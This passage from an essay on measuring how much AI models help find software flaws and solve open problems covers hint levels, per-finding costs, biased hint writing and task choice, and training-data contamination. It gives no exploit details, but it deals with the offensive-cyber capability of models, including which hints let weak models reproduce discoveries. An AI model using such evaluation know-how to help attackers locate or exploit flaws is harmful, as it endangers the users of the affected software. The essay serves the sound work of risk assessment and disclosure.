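A better measure is the cost per confirmed finding:

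(cost of the search + cost of sorting all the alarms) ÷ number of real flaws confirmed.

In this illustration, sorting each alarm costs $50.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | $100 | $1,000 |
| Alarms | 40 | 5 |
| Real flaws among them | 2 | 4 |
| Search cost per real flaw | $50 | $250 |
| Cost per confirmed finding | $1,050 | about $313 |

The cheap model costs a fifth as much when only searching is counted, but over three times as much when the cost of having someone sort its alarms is included. If software could test each alarm for 50 cents, the cheap model would again be the better choice, at $60 per finding. Evaluators should report the costs of searching and sorting separately, so that readers can put in their own figures.

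### A full scan as the baseline

A model can scan the whole program instead of relying on a location hint, so the right baseline for a model with the hint is the same model doing a full scan, including the work of sorting the alarms.

Neither AISLE nor Semgrep made this comparison. A good test would also record how high the flaw ranked on the final list and how much it cost to work down the list to reach it.

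The closest equivalent for an idea hint is to spend the same money on repeated attempts without the hint. For software, an evaluator can also run the model once for each type of flaw in a standard list. If neither approach comes close to the score with the hint, the idea probably adds something that more searching can't, and a developer has a good reason to keep it secret.

### Who writes the hints

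Someone who knows the answer can find it hard to judge how much a hint gives away. The wraparound clue in AISLE's OpenBSD prompt gave away the hardest part of the flaw to notice, though it may have seemed like modest context. Gowers proposed hints for the unit distance problem only after reading the disproof. Before that, nobody knew which of the many possible suggestions would help.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by setting mechanical rules in advance, such as giving the file name at one level and the function name at the next. They can also use hints that became public, such as the title of a bug report or the first announcement of a discovery. When the discovery is an idea, several people could write hints independently, and an expert who doesn't know the answer could try to guess it after reading each one. If the expert immediately guesses the answer from a supposedly vague hint,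 the hint belongs at a higher level.

The hint writers should also not work only for the company whose model is being compared. A company that wants to show its restricted model is uniquely capable could write hints too vague to help its rivals, and a company that sells cheap scanning could write hints that are too specific.

Choosing the tasks in hindsight creates another bias. Suppose two equally good models each find any given flaw in 30% of their attempts. If an evaluator builds a test from the flaws the first model found, and counts those original finds toward its score, the first model scores 100% and the second about 30%. The apparent uplift of 70 percentage points comes entirely from the choice of tasks. Running both models again on the same flaws would remove it, because each would then score about 30%.

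OpenAI did something like this after the unit distance disproof, by measuring how often its models could solve the problem again with different amounts of computing power. These new attempts are much better evidence than the original success alone. But OpenAI picked the problem because a model had solved it, so the attempts don't show how often its models solve open problems in general.

### When the model already knows

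Models may learn a published result during training, so testing them without a hint may measure memory instead of discovery. Yang and colleagues investigated this with 132 real software flaws that had become public since January 2025. They disguised the programs by changing product names, web addresses and other clues, but kept the flaws intact. On 20 of the flaws, six systems succeeded in 21% of attempts with the disguised programs and 41% when the researchers restored the clues.

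A program's name can be a strong unintended hint. When names were visible, the models mentioned specific knowledge of the software in nearly a third of attempts. But some of that knowledge may have been about how the program works, which would also help them find new flaws. A real attacker nearly always knows the program's name, so hiding it could make models look less dangerous than they are.

A test on flaws found after the models' training ended would distinguish between these explanations. If restoring the names still helped, the models would probably be using general knowledge of the software. If it no longer helped, they had probably been remembering published flaws.

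Contamination can distort measured uplift in either direction. The uplift will look too large if only the newer model was exposed to a description of the flaw, and too small if the existing tools were too, because both models will then succeed. People can also find answers. A few participants in a study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues came across test questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early for one set of questions.

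The best time to run the test is after a discovery and before its disclosure. The developer then has the full result and can write the hints, while open models can't yet have learned the result. Evaluators can run those models on their own machines, without sending the hints to anyone else. They would then know whether naming the file or the method in the disclosure would let a weak model reproduce the discovery.

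### Do hinted scores exaggerate the danger?

The main objection to such tests is that attackers seldom get an accurate hint from someone who knows the answer. Reporting that an open model can exploit 70% of flaws would be misleading if the model needed information that almost nobody has. In the leak example, if an attacker has a 1% chance of getting the hint, the weak model's overall chance of success is 2.7% rather than 70%.

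This is a good reason to publish the score for each level with an estimate of how likely attackers are to have that hint, but not to leave out the hinted levels. The likelihood is close to 100% for a flaw that an open-source project has just patched in public, but it may be very low for a secret method known to a few researchers, until someone reveals it.

Real hints are also less reliable than those in most tests. If ten rumours are circulating and only one is true, an attacker may have to follow all ten, which takes much more work and produces more false alarms. Tests that include wrong hints can measure both effects. Some attackers, though, are experts who can come up with the right idea themselves and need the model only to carry it out, so an unhinted score understates how much the model can help them.

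Success in a test isn't the same as harm in the real world, whether or not the model was given hints. AISI's network had no security team watching it, and Hong and colleagues found that models which do well on biology questions gave novices little help in a laboratory. This is a reason to make tests more realistic at every level of hinting, rather than to test only the lowest level.

Publishing the results carries some risk, because attackers can see from a large gain at one level what kind of information to look for. Evaluators can limit this risk by publishing average scores and keeping the individual tasks and hints private. The developer could still use the detailed results to decide what to disclose and to set a second safety threshold, based on how often the best open model succeeds when given the hint.
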